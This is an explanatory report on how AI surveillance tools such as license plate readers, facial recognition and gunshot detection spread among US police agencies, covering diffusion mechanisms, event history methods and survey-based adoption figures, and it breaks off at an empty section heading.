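# How AI Surveillance Tools Spread Among Police Agencies and What Predicts Adoption

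## What are AI surveillance tools, and how does a police agency come to have one?

AI surveillance tools help police watch, identify or forecast, using software to do part of the recognizing that an officer would otherwise do by eye, ear or memory. The main ones in the United States are license plate readers, facial recognition, predictive policing, gunshot detection, video search, and the real-time crime centers that connect the others. Police departments, sheriff's offices and other public bodies (all called "agencies" here) choose their own technology, mostly one local government at a time, rather than receiving it from a national authority. Yet the tools have spread in waves, with many agencies making the same choice within a few years. Policy diffusion, in which one government's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice, is one way to explain those waves.

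The label "AI" is loose. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), a report to the president, uses a federal definition that excludes no system for being too simple, and it notes that most AI in criminal justice at the time was conventional statistics. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026), which RAND researchers wrote for the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, says that the tools differ widely in sophistication and in how much they influence human judgment, but that people often discuss and govern them as one category.

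### The tools

A license plate reader is a camera, on a pole or a patrol car, that photographs passing vehicles. Computer vision, the AI part of the system, finds the plate and turns it into text, often along with the vehicle's type and color. The system then checks the plate against "hot lists" of wanted vehicles and alerts an officer to a match. It also stores the time and place of each sighting, so police can later look up where a car has been. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026) attributes most of the recent scrutiny to this searchable database.

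Facial recognition software converts a face in a photo into a set of numbers, called a template, and scores its similarity to other templates. In an investigation, an officer submits a photo of an unknown person, and the software returns a list of candidates from a gallery of known faces, typically arrest or driver's license photos. Someone then has to check the candidates. By late 2024, the Department of Justice knew of seven publicly reported mistaken arrests associated with the technology, almost all of Black people.

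Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. The AI is a statistical model, which can be simple. In a 2016 National Institute of Justice forecasting contest using data from Portland, Oregon, simple and sophisticated models did about equally well, though this may not be true in other cities. Because the records reflect where officers have patrolled as well as where crime happened, the forecasts can lead police to patrol the same streets again, and the arrests they make there become data for the next forecast.

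Gunshot detection relies on microphones spread over a neighborhood. In ShotSpotter, the best-known system, each sensor records the exact time of a bang, the system triangulates the location, an algorithm classifies the sound, and company staff listen to it before police get an alert, according to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions*. SoundThinking told AP that its reviewers agreed with the algorithm more than 90 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't show how often both were wrong. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that error rates in the field are hard to establish.

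Video search lets an investigator query recorded footage instead of watching it. Computer vision identifies objects such as weapons in each image, and experts quoted in Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* expect it to process hours of footage in minutes.

A real-time crime center is a room, or increasingly a software platform, where staff watch feeds from cameras, plate readers and sensors together and pass on what they find to officers in the street. Much of its AI is in the tools that supply those feeds. SoundThinking, for instance, advertises that a gunshot alert can turn cameras toward the shot and mark the location on the center's map. Connections like this give an agency that already has one tool an added reason to get another.

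### Who decides

*Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (Gardner and Scott, 2022) counted 17,541 state and local agencies with at least the equivalent of one full-time sworn officer (one with general arrest powers). The total includes 11,824 local police departments and 3,051 sheriffs' offices. The rest are mostly special-purpose forces, such as those of universities, school districts and transit systems, along with constables, marshals, tribal police and 49 state agencies. Texas has 1,935 agencies and Hawaii has eight.

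Most police agencies are small. About 40 percent have fewer than ten officers and 69 percent have 24 or fewer. Only 1,268 agencies, about 7 percent, have 100 or more, but they employ 64 percent of all full-time sworn officers. If every one of these large agencies adopted a tool and no smaller agency did, a count of agencies would put adoption at 7 percent, even though the adopters employed nearly two-thirds of the country's officers. Counting agencies is useful for studying how governments make decisions, but it is not enough to estimate how many people live under surveillance.

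Several people in each jurisdiction share the decision. A police chief usually answers to a mayor or city manager, and a sheriff usually answers directly to voters. Either may propose a tool and, if the price is low enough, approve the purchase. City and county councils control budgets and vote on larger contracts. In 2026, for example, the Maui County Council in Hawaii approved $1.7 million for more police technology, including drones and cameras with AI support, Stateline reported. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008), a study of how antismoking laws spread among American cities, points out that diffusion researchers who write that "a city" learned or copied something are using shorthand for all these people.

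State governments can overrule cities, which have no sovereignty of their own under the Constitution. *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (Chen, 2026) describes a law that Connecticut's legislature passed that year to set conditions and restrictions on plate readers. Other states have their own rules or none. The Congressional Research Service calls the result a patchwork and finds no federal framework written specifically for police use of plate readers. Rules on facial recognition also vary. Some places have banned police from using it, while agencies elsewhere use it without any law or policy written for it.

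### Getting a tool, and getting rid of it

The oldest route is to buy the equipment outright. Large departments sometimes build their own software, as New York's police did with predictive algorithms in 2013. Agencies now more often subscribe, paying a yearly fee while the vendor owns and maintains the system. They may also take a free trial. Some use another agency's system, which is common for facial recognition. The FBI runs a photo search system with over 67 million arrest photos, and it can bring in results from 17 state agencies and two federal ones. A small department can therefore have a face searched without owning any software.

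How an agency gets a tool affects who takes part in the decision. A large purchase normally comes before a council, but a subscription may fit inside an operating budget, a free trial may need no appropriation, and access through a neighboring agency or a state office may need only an agreement between the two agencies. None of this is improper, but it means a tool can be in use before the elected officials who would have to fund it have discussed it.

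Police agencies adopt a tool in recognizable steps, though they may skip some or get stuck between them. First, a chief hears about the tool from a colleague, at a conference or from a salesperson. A trial may follow, then a contract, then routine use, when officers no longer think of the tool as new. Some agencies later stop using the tool or end the contract, as many have recently done with plate readers. The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026) places most small and mid-sized agencies somewhere between thinking about AI, experimenting with it and using a purchased product. When the institute, a research nonprofit, polled 217 people at a conference on police accreditation, 38 percent said their agency was using AI, 32 percent said it was testing or evaluating tools, and 20 percent said it was not using any. The poll is better evidence that agencies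 go through a testing stage than of how many use AI for surveillance, because one conference audience is a poor sample of American policing and the uses people mentioned included drafting emails and press releases.

That in-between stage is one reason "has adopted" can mean different things. The software company Mark43 told Stateline that dozens of agencies were using, testing or evaluating its AI features, combining three different situations in one number. Researchers have also grouped such cases together. A 2016 Georgetown Law study of facial recognition, which the Department of Justice cites, drew on records requests to 106 agencies and reported that at least 53 used it, had used it or planned to.

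Lists of the agencies that use a tool can also become outdated. The Atlas of Surveillance, a public database maintained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, depends heavily on students and volunteers who each spend 20 to 30 minutes looking for news stories, press releases and meeting minutes about one technology in one place. Staff and interns then check each entry. EFF's *Methodology* warns that an agency may since have abandoned a listed tool without any reporter writing about it, and that facial recognition is especially hard to track because local governments have abruptly frozen or banned it. Because adoption makes the news but quiet abandonment often doesn't, an adoption curve (the share of agencies that have adopted, plotted over time) drawn from such a list will tend to climb even in years when agencies are dropping the tool.

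In this report, adoption means an agency's first authorized use of a tool, whether the agency bought it, tried it free or reached it through another agency. A department that has its state police run a face search counts, and so does one that accepts a free trial and never pays. A department doesn't count merely because an officer signed up for a service without its permission, or because it signed a contract for cameras that nobody has yet switched on. This broad definition will give higher totals than a count of contracts would.

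### Policy diffusion and its mechanisms

In *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, Gilardi (2016) uses a definition that most political scientists now accept, in which diffusion happens when governments' decisions depend systematically on earlier choices by other governments. A tool can therefore spread widely without diffusing. If car thefts rise sharply across a state and fifty towns each buy plate readers for that reason alone, the purchases cluster in time and place, but no town has influenced another. Gilardi adds that researchers can study how governments abandon policies in the same way they study how governments adopt them, which matters for a technology that agencies have been both adopting and canceling.

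Four mechanisms could carry a tool from one police agency to the next.

Learning means adopting or rejecting a tool because of evidence about its results elsewhere. For example, a chief might ask the next town how many stolen cars its plate readers helped recover, and decide based on the answer. Results can also be political or practical, as when a sheriff holds off on surveillance cameras after seeing a neighboring council lose an election over them. The evidence can go out of date. In 2017, the best facial recognition algorithm in a federal test missed 22 percent of true matches. By 2024, algorithms commonly missed under 1 percent, with a slightly looser standard for false matches. A chief relying on a colleague's bad experience from 2017 would be judging current products by much less accurate ones.

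Emulation is copying an agency because of its standing, or adopting a practice because it has become normal, regardless of results. Shipan and Volden call it imitation and distinguish it from learning because the imitator focuses on the government that has the policy rather than on the policy itself. They compare it to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. A small police department emulates when it installs license plate readers because the big city nearby has them and a modern department is supposed to. As a sign of emulation, Gilardi describes a shift in who has to make the case. Early on, supporters have to argue for a new practice, but once it is normal, opponents have to argue against it.

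Vendor influence is adoption caused by the seller's own efforts, such as free trials, bundles, help with grant applications and contract terms. For example, SoundThinking says in its company history that it began selling gunshot detection as a subscription instead of a capital purchase after a new chief executive took over in 2010, and that this change, among others, sped up adoption. The company is describing its own success, but the explanation is plausible because a smaller yearly bill is easier to get through a budget.

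In resource sharing, other governments supply money, data or systems that make it easier for an agency to adopt a tool. The FBI's photo system is one example, and a state grant for a county's first cameras would be another. Shared data can also produce a network effect, in which a tool becomes more valuable to each agency as more agencies use it. For example, a plate reader search that covers forty towns can find a car that a search of one town would miss.

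Political scientists don't usually list vendor influence and resource sharing among the mechanisms of diffusion, and the two fit its definition only partly. If a company mails the same offer to every police chief in a state, many agencies may sign contracts without any of them having influenced another. Diffusion occurs when earlier customers make later ones more or less likely to buy, for example because the salesperson can point to them or because their cameras make the network worth joining.

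The wider literature also lists competition, in which governments react to one another to attract or keep resources, and coercion, in which a higher government forces the choice. A town that bought cameras because it feared its neighbors' cameras would push car thieves its way would be close to competition. Shipan and Volden's example of coercion is the federal threat to withhold highway money from states that would not lower their speed limits or raise their drinking ages. Similarly, an amendment to a House bill in the current Congress would have barred recipients of federal highway funds from using plate readers.

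## How can researchers tell that one agency's choice influenced another's?

Three neighboring towns that sign contracts for license plate readers within eighteen months may have influenced one another, or they may only have shared a run of car thefts, a state grant or a salesperson. A map of adoptions would look the same in either case. To show influence, researchers must show that a town became more likely to adopt because its neighbor had, beyond the effect of what the two had in common.

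*State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) reviewed several ways political scientists had tried to get around this problem. Some had compared governments that had a policy by a certain date with governments that didn't, but this uses one year's data to explain decisions made over decades. Others had checked whether adopters' neighbors adopted more often, which has the same difficulty as the example of the three towns. A few had asked officials whom they followed. This can identify real influence, but by the time of the survey, many of the officials who made the early decisions have left or don't remember them reliably.

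Berry and Berry proposed event history analysis instead, a method that other researchers were already using to study job changes, bankruptcies and deaths. It estimates how each factor raises or lowers the chance that an event will happen in a given period. Hundreds of diffusion studies have used it since, according to Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*

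### Event history analysis

The data form a table with one row per agency per year. Suppose a state's first police plate readers arrive in 2018. Every agency in the state gets a row for 2018, with a 1 if it adopted that year and a 0 if it didn't. A town that adopts in 2021 has three 0s and then a 1. Its rows end there because an agency can adopt for the first time only once. A town that still has no plate readers when the data end has only 0s. The agencies with a row in a given year are the "risk set," meaning those still able to adopt.

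An agency in a state that bans police facial recognition can't lawfully adopt it, so researchers should exclude that agency from the risk set while the ban lasts. The standard method assumes that every agency would adopt eventually, which is doubtful for a two-person constable's office. Mallinson and Jansa point to "cure" models, which also estimate the probability that a government will never adopt. Researchers also need to know the year each agency started using a tool, so a list of current users isn't enough.

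The hazard is the chance that an agency in the risk set adopts during the year. Nobody can observe a chance, only the 0s and 1s, so researchers estimate it, often with an equation like this one:

logit(hazard) = time term + b × agency traits + c × share of neighbors that have adopted

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of adopting divided by the chance of not adopting. Using the logit keeps every predicted chance between 0 and 100 percent. The time term accounts for anything that affects all agencies at once, such as a falling price or a national news story. Each trait, such as the crime rate, the budget or the number of officers, has its own b. Researchers usually use trait values from the previous year so that the tool itself can't have changed them. The number c measures how much the neighbors add to the prediction once the other terms are included. If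 towns adopted together only because their crime rates and budgets were alike, the traits should account for the pattern and c should be near zero.

Suppose an agency's hazard is 5 percent when none of its neighbors has adopted, and c is 1.5. Its odds of adopting are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Once half the neighbors have adopted, the logit rises by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which multiplies the odds by e^0.75, or about 2.1. The odds are now about 0.111, which corresponds to a hazard of 0.111 ÷ 1.111, or about 10 percent.

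Small yearly differences add up. At 5 percent a year, the chance of not adopting for five years is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 0.77, so the chance of adopting within that time is about 23 percent. At 10 percent a year, it is about 41 percent. This assumes that the share of neighbors that have adopted stays at one half. If every neighbor had adopted, the yearly hazard would be about 19 percent.

The same c raises the hazard by less for an agency that was unlikely to adopt. If the hazard starts at 0.5 percent, adoption by half the neighbors raises it only to about 1 percent. The odds double in both cases, but one agency's hazard rises by five percentage points and the other's by half a point.

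Researchers also have to choose whether to measure the share or the number of neighbors that have adopted. Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke (2014), in *Persistent Policy Pathways*, explain that this choice reflects a view of how influence works. Using the share implies that neighbors that haven't adopted discourage adoption, while using the number implies that they have no effect. For plate readers, researchers must also decide how to treat neighbors that adopted and then canceled, since it isn't obvious that a canceled contract should count as encouragement.

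### The lottery study

Berry and Berry tried the method on state lotteries, which began in New Hampshire in 1964, recently enough for good yearly data to exist. They followed the 48 contiguous states through 1986, when 27 had a lottery. Their main estimate used 857 state-years, and a state adopted a lottery in only about 3 percent of them. They used a probit model, which is similar to a logit. It included the number of bordering states that already had a lottery, along with the state's finances, average income, the share of residents in fundamentalist religions, the governor's election cycle, and whether one party controlled the state government.

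States with more lottery neighbors were still more likely to adopt after accounting for all of these factors. For an otherwise average state in an election year, the predicted chance of adopting was 1.3 percent with no lottery next door, 4.2 percent with two, and 11 percent with four. In the year after an election, when a popular measure helps politicians least, the chance rose only from 0.1 percent with none to 2.2 percent with four. Richer states were more likely to adopt, and states with more fundamentalists were less likely. Divided governments were more likely to adopt than unified ones, the opposite of what Berry and Berry had predicted. They also counted poor finances as a confirmed cause, though that estimate fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

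Berry and Berry took the larger neighbor effect in election years as support for the theory that outside examples matter more to politicians who already have a motive to act. The theory may well be true, but their equation has no separate term for it. Probit and logit curves are nearly flat close to zero, so a factor that raises the chance of adoption adds more percentage points to a 1 percent chance than to a 0.1 percent chance, as with the two invented agencies above.

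Lutter's *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964 - 2007* extended the analysis by two decades and found that regional competition, finances, politics and social acceptance affected adoption. The longer record helps because estimates can shift while a policy is still spreading.

This method can remove only the shared causes that researchers have measured, which is an important limit for police technology. Crime rates and budgets are public, but sales calls mostly aren't. If one salesperson works through a county town by town, each town will appear to follow its neighbors, and c will be large even if the chiefs never spoke to each other. *Peer effect analysis with latent processes* (2025), a study of decisions that can't be undone, presents a way to separate the influence of peers' choices from the influence of their traits and from shared circumstances by modeling, in continuous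 time, the order in which people decided. Even then, the separation depends on meeting strong data requirements. A first adoption fits this setup because it can happen only once, but public records often give only the month of a council vote.

### Comparing pairs of governments

A dataset with one row per agency can show how many neighbors had adopted, but it can't easily record what those neighbors were like or how their tools performed. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) used one row for each pair of states in a given year, with one state as the possible sender of a policy and the other as the possible receiver. Every pair appears twice, so each state takes both roles.

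Gilardi and Füglister (2008), in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*, illustrate this with invented data on Swiss cantons. Zurich switches from policy 1 to policy 2 in 2002. Geneva and Bern both had policy 2 the year before, so the rows that pair Zurich with each of them get a 1 for 2002. Schwyz had policy 1, so the row that pairs Zurich with Schwyz gets a 0. A 1 means only that Zurich moved toward a policy the other canton already had. Zurich may have copied Geneva, Bern, both or neither. Gilardi and Füglister stress that nobody observes the influence. Researchers have to estimate it from patterns across many rows.

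With this setup, a row can include facts about the sender. Volden studied changes to state children's health insurance programs from 1998 to 2001 and found that states were more likely to copy successful programs than failing ones, especially when the change lowered costs. States also followed others with similar politics, populations and budgets, not only their neighbors. Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, used pairs of countries to study cuts in unemployment benefits and separated the reforms' policy effects from their electoral effects. Right-wing governments tended to pay more attention to the electoral effects. A researcher studying police agencies could record how many stolen cars the sender recovered, or whether its sheriff lost the next election.

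In studies that compare pairs of agencies, nearly every agency that adopts late in a wave will match dozens or hundreds of earlier adopters, whether or not it paid attention to them. *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (Boehmke 2009) used simulated data to show that the usual version of this method therefore greatly overstates copying. Counting only the pairs in which one agency had something to copy from the other gave much more accurate results.

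The tables also become very large. The 17,541 state and local agencies in the 2018 census would make about 308 million sender-receiver pairs per year, so a study of police would have to be limited to one state or a sample of agencies. Even then, one town's decision would appear in many rows, and an analyst who treated each row as independent evidence would be far too confident in the results.

### Inferring who follows whom

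Most agency-by-agency studies assume in advance who influences whom, usually neighbors. Desmarais and colleagues instead inferred the network from adoption dates. They applied an algorithm to 187 policies that had spread among the states. It draws a tie from one state to another when the second has repeatedly adopted policies soon after the first and other early adopters don't explain the pattern as well. They did this separately for each year from 1960 to 2009, using only earlier adoptions. The best predictions came from 300 ties inferred from the previous 35 years.

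Only 10 to 20 percent of the ties joined states that share a border, so a study of neighbors alone may miss most of the influence. As a check, Desmarais and colleagues searched newspapers for articles describing a law as "modeled after" a particular state's. States that sent out more ties also had more such articles, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation fell to about 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the weight of New York and California.

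They then reran the lottery study. A state's chance of adopting rose by 24 percentage points on average when the number of adopters among the states it usually follows went from zero to seven. Adding the inferred network improved prediction only modestly. Across five reruns of earlier work, it raised the share of cases classified correctly by one to three percentage points in four and did not raise it in the fifth. *A diffusion network event history estimator* later combined the two steps, so researchers can infer the network inside the event history model.

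Shared causes can also produce inferred ties. Desmarais and colleagues generated artificial adoptions that depended only on states' traits, and the algorithm still inferred ties between states with similar traits. Among police agencies, if two towns bought cameras, drones and body-worn video from the same sales representative and one town always bought first, they would look like a leader and a follower even if neither influenced the other. The method also needs adoption dates for many tools, so researchers would learn little from data on plate readers alone.

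### Which mechanism was it?

Berry and Berry proposed three reasons why a neighboring state's lottery could influence a state to adopt its own. It gave officials information about an uncertain policy, it led voters to want a lottery too, and it drew away residents who crossed the border to buy tickets. All three raise the same coefficient in the equation, so even a sound estimate of influence doesn't show which reasons applied.

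Researchers have often interpreted that number as evidence of whichever mechanism interested them. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) reviewed 114 diffusion articles published from 1990 to 2012 and found that studies used the same measure for different mechanisms and different measures for the same mechanism. By Gilardi's count, geographic proximity was a measure of learning in 10 cases, emulation in 11 and competition in 3.

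To tell learning, competition, imitation and coercion apart, Shipan and Volden looked for a prediction unique to each. They studied antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. A city can learn from places of any size, near or far, so they measured learning by the share of the state's population that other cities' laws already covered. Cities should compete for restaurant customers only within the distance people will drive for a meal, so they measured competition by the number of people within ten miles who lived in cities without the law. They expected cities to imitate bigger ones, so they measured imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had adopted a law. They measured coercion by state laws, including those that forbid cities to pass their own.

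Each measure predicted adoption when Shipan and Volden tested it alone. The odds of adoption were three times as high for a city whose nearest bigger neighbor had the law. But the measures overlap, because a nearby big city that adopts the law also adds to the population covered and no longer threatens to take customers. With all the measures in one equation, the odds were only about 1.6 times as high, mostly because the learning measure was included. A study that tested only imitation would have reported nearly twice the effect.

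Shipan and Volden also used timing to tell the mechanisms apart. A city that wants to look like its big neighbor should act soon or lose interest, whereas evidence and competitive pressure last. When they based their estimates on conditions two years earlier, the imitation effect dropped by almost half, while the learning and competition effects each dropped by less than a quarter. Imitation was also weaker in larger cities and disappeared at a population of about 1.2 million.

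Shipan and Volden's learning measure won't work for police tools without changes. It counts how much opportunity cities had to learn, and they justify it by noting that antismoking laws had good results and few cities repealed them. Plate readers have a disputed record and many cancellations. A police chief could learn from their widespread use either to buy them or to avoid them, and researchers can't tell which from a count of users.

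For the four mechanisms in police adoption, the distinguishing predictions might look like this:

| Mechanism | What it predicts that the others don't | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Good results elsewhere raise the hazard, and bad results lower it | Cars recovered, cases solved, errors and lawsuits at earlier adopters |
| Emulation | Agencies soon follow a prestigious department, whatever its results | Council minutes and the reasons chiefs gave at the time |
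| Vendor influence | The hazard jumps after a sales visit, trial or discount | Sales logs, trial dates and contracts |
| Resource sharing | The hazard jumps when money arrives or a neighbor joins the same data system | Grant dates and data-sharing agreements |

The most direct test of learning uses outcome data, as Volden's study did, but it works only if earlier adopters measured their results. If a tool spreads before anyone has published results, published results can't explain its spread, though chiefs may still be sharing impressions by phone.

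Staggered grants can help with both influence and mechanism. Suppose a state scores applications for camera money and funds every agency above 70 points. Agencies at 69 and 71 are probably much alike, so a gap in their adoption shows the effect of the money. A researcher can then compare towns next to agencies that scored 71 with towns next to agencies that scored 69. If the first group adopts more, although it received no money, the funded agencies' choice probably influenced it. Gilardi gives two conditions for using a government's circumstances to stand in for its policy. The circumstances must be as good as random, and they may affect the outcome only through the policy. A salesperson who visits a newly funded agency and also stops at the next town would break the second condition.

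Sales records would reveal that salesperson's involvement. They could also show why neighboring agencies all use the same company's cameras. The company may have canvassed the area, or each agency may have joined because the others' data made the system more useful. With the dates of the first sales contact, the free trial and the data-sharing agreement, a researcher could see which came before the decision. Companies rarely have a reason to publish these records, but public records requests to the agencies can turn up some of the emails and contracts.

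Researchers can also look for influence where there shouldn't be any. Gilardi describes a study by Lloyd, Simmons and Stewart, who found that laws against human trafficking spread among countries connected by many roads. They also tested related laws that had no reason to follow roads, such as those on money laundering, and found no such pattern. If plate readers spread along highways because agencies want to track cars across town lines, then software for writing police reports shouldn't spread the same way. If it does, the highway pattern probably has another cause, such as sales routes.

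Later purchases can also help distinguish learning from other kinds of influence. Boehmke and Witmer's *Disentangling Diffusion* studied state agreements that allow gambling on tribal land. It found, as predicted, that learning from other states affected a state's first agreement but not its later expansion of gaming, when the state had its own experience, while competition affected both. Similarly, a police department that already has plate readers can rely on its own experience when deciding whether to buy more, but it still gains from a neighbor's data. If neighbors' adoptions continue to predict the size of its orders after the first contract, shared data would be a likelier explanation than learning.

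Researchers could also run experiments that vary what agencies learn about each other. Gilardi thinks diffusion scholars use too few experiments, and cites one by Butler and colleagues that was part of a national survey of municipal officials. In policing, researchers might send half the chiefs in a state a summary of another county's results with plate readers, send the other half a note saying only that the county had bought them, and compare how many in each group ask for a quote. This would show what information persuades chiefs in a letter, but different information may persuade them at a conference or in a sales meeting.

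## How many agencies use these tools, and which adopt first?

In 2020, the latest year with national figures for agencies of all sizes, roughly one in five American police agencies used license plate readers, and fewer than one in ten used facial recognition. Nearly all of the largest agencies used plate readers. These figures come from surveys of which agencies had a tool on a given date, so they show which kinds of agencies were ahead, but they lack the adoption dates that event history analysis needs.

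### Four ways to count

The most careful count is the Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics survey, or LEMAS, which the Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the Department of Justice, has run periodically since 1987. The bureau's plan for the 2020 survey, *Part B. Collection of Information Employing Statistical Methods*, includes every agency with at least 100 full-time-equivalent officers and samples smaller ones within size groups, down to agencies with a single officer. LEMAS leaves out campus, school and transit police, along with sheriffs' offices that only run jails or guard courts. The bureau took until November 2023 to publish its 2020 figures on technology. For the 2024 survey, it proposed only minimal changes to the questions so that it could measure trends.

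The Atlas of Surveillance is more current. EFF last updated it on August 11, 2026, and more than 1,300 students and volunteers had contributed by February 2025. Many of their assignments start from GovSpend, a database of government purchasing records, so the Atlas is probably more likely to include a purchase than a free trial or a search run through a neighbor's system. Entries can also be out of date. In August 2026, the Atlas still listed 107 plate readers for Victorville, California, a count from November 2021. If an agency isn't listed, it may have no tools, or nobody may have looked. The Atlas is therefore useful for confirming that a particular agency has had a tool, but not for estimating what share of agencies have one.

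Academic researchers can ask questions the government doesn't, such as why an agency has no tool, but most police chiefs don't answer their surveys. For *Surveying Surveillance*, Oliver and Kugler invited 7,339 heads of local law enforcement agencies in June and July 2020 and got answers to their main questions from 432 departments, a response rate of about 6 percent. For *Understanding Body-Worn Camera Diffusion in U.S. Policing*, Nix, Todak and Tregle (2020) mailed a survey to municipal chiefs in 2018 and got a response rate of 27 percent. Nobody knows how the missing answers bias the results. Chiefs who are proud of their equipment may be more eager to reply, but those with the most surveillance may be the least willing to discuss it.

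Reported adoption also depends on how the question is worded. Oliver and Kugler asked departments twice about cameras in public places. When the cameras were one item in a list, 32.3 percent reported using them. When the question stood alone and began by saying that police often place cameras in streets, parks and transit systems, 43.9 percent did.

Vendors know who their customers are, but they choose what to publish. In 2015, the two largest makers of body-worn cameras reported having sold devices to 41 percent of American departments, according to Nix and colleagues. The figure is plausible, since federal surveys found that up to a third of agencies used the cameras around 2013 and nearly half did in 2016. But a sale isn't the same as use. The figure would include a department that bought three cameras to test, but not one that bought only from a smaller company. Vendors also have little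 reason to subtract former customers.

All four sources depend on someone disclosing the tool. Many departments don't report using ShotSpotter, and researchers often have to find out through public records requests. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) shows that searching radio traffic for the word "ShotSpotter" can also reveal that a department uses it, because officers often mention it when they respond to an alert. This method should work well for tools that send out patrol cars, but less well for facial recognition, because an investigator who runs a face search at a desk has no reason to mention it over the radio.

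### How common each tool is

The table below gives the 2020 figures. The figures for sheriffs' offices come from LEMAS, as published in *Sheriffs' Offices, Procedures, Policies, and Technology, 2020* (Brooks 2023). The figures for local police come from Oliver and Kugler's survey, which covered places with more than 1,000 residents.

| Tool | Sheriffs' offices that used it | Deputies who worked in those offices | Local police departments that used it |
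|---|---|---|---|
| License plate readers | 20.1% | 60.7% | 23.8% |
| Facial recognition | 3.9% | 22.2% | 9.7% |
| Predictive policing | 11.8% | 37.8% | Not asked |
| Gunshot detection | 4.0% | 11.9% | Not asked |
| Fixed cameras in public places | 36.1% | 43.9% | 32.3% or 43.9%, depending on the wording |

Neither source has a figure for real-time crime centers or video search.

The gap between sheriffs and local police on facial recognition may be partly due to how the survey questions were worded. LEMAS covered technologies that an office regularly used, while Oliver and Kugler asked whether a department used or had access to facial recognition "of any kind." Of the departments that had it, only 18.4 percent used it often in investigations, and 73.7 percent used it rarely. Since access through another agency counts as adoption here, the higher figure is the better measure. It may still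 understate use, because some officers have used facial recognition services without their superiors' knowledge.

The figure for predictive policing is the hardest to interpret. LEMAS asked whether an office used data for predictive policing, which could mean anything from a commercial program to an analyst's spreadsheet. Among sheriffs' offices with 500 or more deputies, 79 percent said yes. In a survey from around 2014, 28 percent of agencies with 250 or more officers reported using predictive analytics software. Use may have grown between the surveys, but the questions also differed, since agencies can forecast crime without buying predictive software.

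Roughly 3,000 police departments and sheriffs' offices had plate readers in 2020. This estimate starts from Oliver and Kugler's sample, in which nearly half the departments served 10,000 people or more, whereas more than two-thirds of all local departments serve fewer. Correcting for this lowers the share with plate readers from 23.8 percent to about 21 percent, or about 2,500 of the roughly 11,800 local police departments that Goodison (2022) counted in *Local Police Departments Personnel, 2020*. The rest of the estimate comes from adding a fifth of the nearly 2,900 sheriffs' offices. The true number could be several hundred higher or lower because so few departments answered. It has probably risen since, although hundreds of local governments dropped their plate readers in 2025 and 2026.

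Published estimates of plate reader use from the early 2010s range from 16 percent to 70 percent, mostly because they cover different agencies. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Local Police Departments, 2013* (2015) reports that about one in six local departments used them, including most of those serving 25,000 or more people. A survey of 305 local, state and tribal agencies put the figure at 23 percent, and a RAND study put it at about 70 percent. Strom (2016), who reviewed these estimates in *Research on the Impact of Technology on Policing Strategy*, found a similar spread within one survey, with plate readers in use at 20 percent of all agencies and 70 percent of those with 250 or more officers.

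### Large agencies go first

Agency size is the strongest and most consistent predictor of who has these tools. Brooks found plate readers in 90 percent of sheriffs' offices with 500 or more deputies, 61 percent of those with 100 to 249, and 25 percent of those with 25 to 49. About 4 percent of offices with 24 or fewer deputies had them, but that estimate is imprecise because so few of the sampled offices did. Local police show the same pattern. By 2020, every department serving more than a million people used plate readers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology*.

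*The Rapid Diffusion of License Plate Readers in US Law Enforcement Agencies* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of a representative sample of agencies with 100 or more officers. At least two-thirds used plate readers, more than three times the share ten years earlier. The agencies had about eight readers each on average, more than double the earlier number. Lum and colleagues think federal and state funding, advocacy by police leaders and the technology's intuitive appeal probably drove the increase, but they don't estimate the effects of these factors. The results don't cover smaller agencies, which are the great majority.

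Oliver and Kugler did reach small departments. In places with fewer than 2,600 people, 7.4 percent of departments used plate readers, compared with 15.8 percent in places with up to 10,000 people and 36 percent in larger ones. The share partnering with Ring, the doorbell camera company, rose from 6.3 percent in the smallest places to 22.9 percent in the largest, and the share using drones rose from 4.4 percent to 45 percent. The smallest group had only 68 departments, so its 7.4 percent for plate readers is five departments.

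Facial recognition hardly varied with town size in the same survey, from 7.4 percent in the smallest places to 10.6 percent in the largest. This may be because departments can borrow facial recognition systems, while a town usually has to pay for its own cameras. Only six departments named their system, but four of them named one that a government shares among many agencies, such as JNET, Pennsylvania's justice network. The LEMAS figures fit this explanation less well. Among sheriffs' offices, regular use of facial recognition ran from 2.6 percent in the smallest to 31 percent in the largest, though both estimates are imprecise. Small agencies may have access about as often as large ones but use it much less.

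Body-worn cameras are not an AI surveillance tool by themselves, but researchers have studied their spread more closely than that of most police technology. The relationship between agency size and adoption has changed over time. In Strom's survey, large agencies were less likely than agencies overall to have used the cameras. In 2018, Nix and colleagues found them in 64 percent of departments with 100 or more officers and 47 percent of smaller ones. By 2020, Oliver and Kugler found them most often in departments in places with fewer than 2,600 people (70.6 percent), and Brooks found little difference between large and small sheriffs' offices.

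Oliver and Kugler suggest that a federal grant program that began in 2015 may have paid for many of the small departments' cameras, and that public demands for accountability reached small towns as well as cities. If outside money and pressure can close the gap between large and small agencies, then some of the apparent effect of size is due to large agencies usually having more money and facing more pressure.

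### What size may stand for

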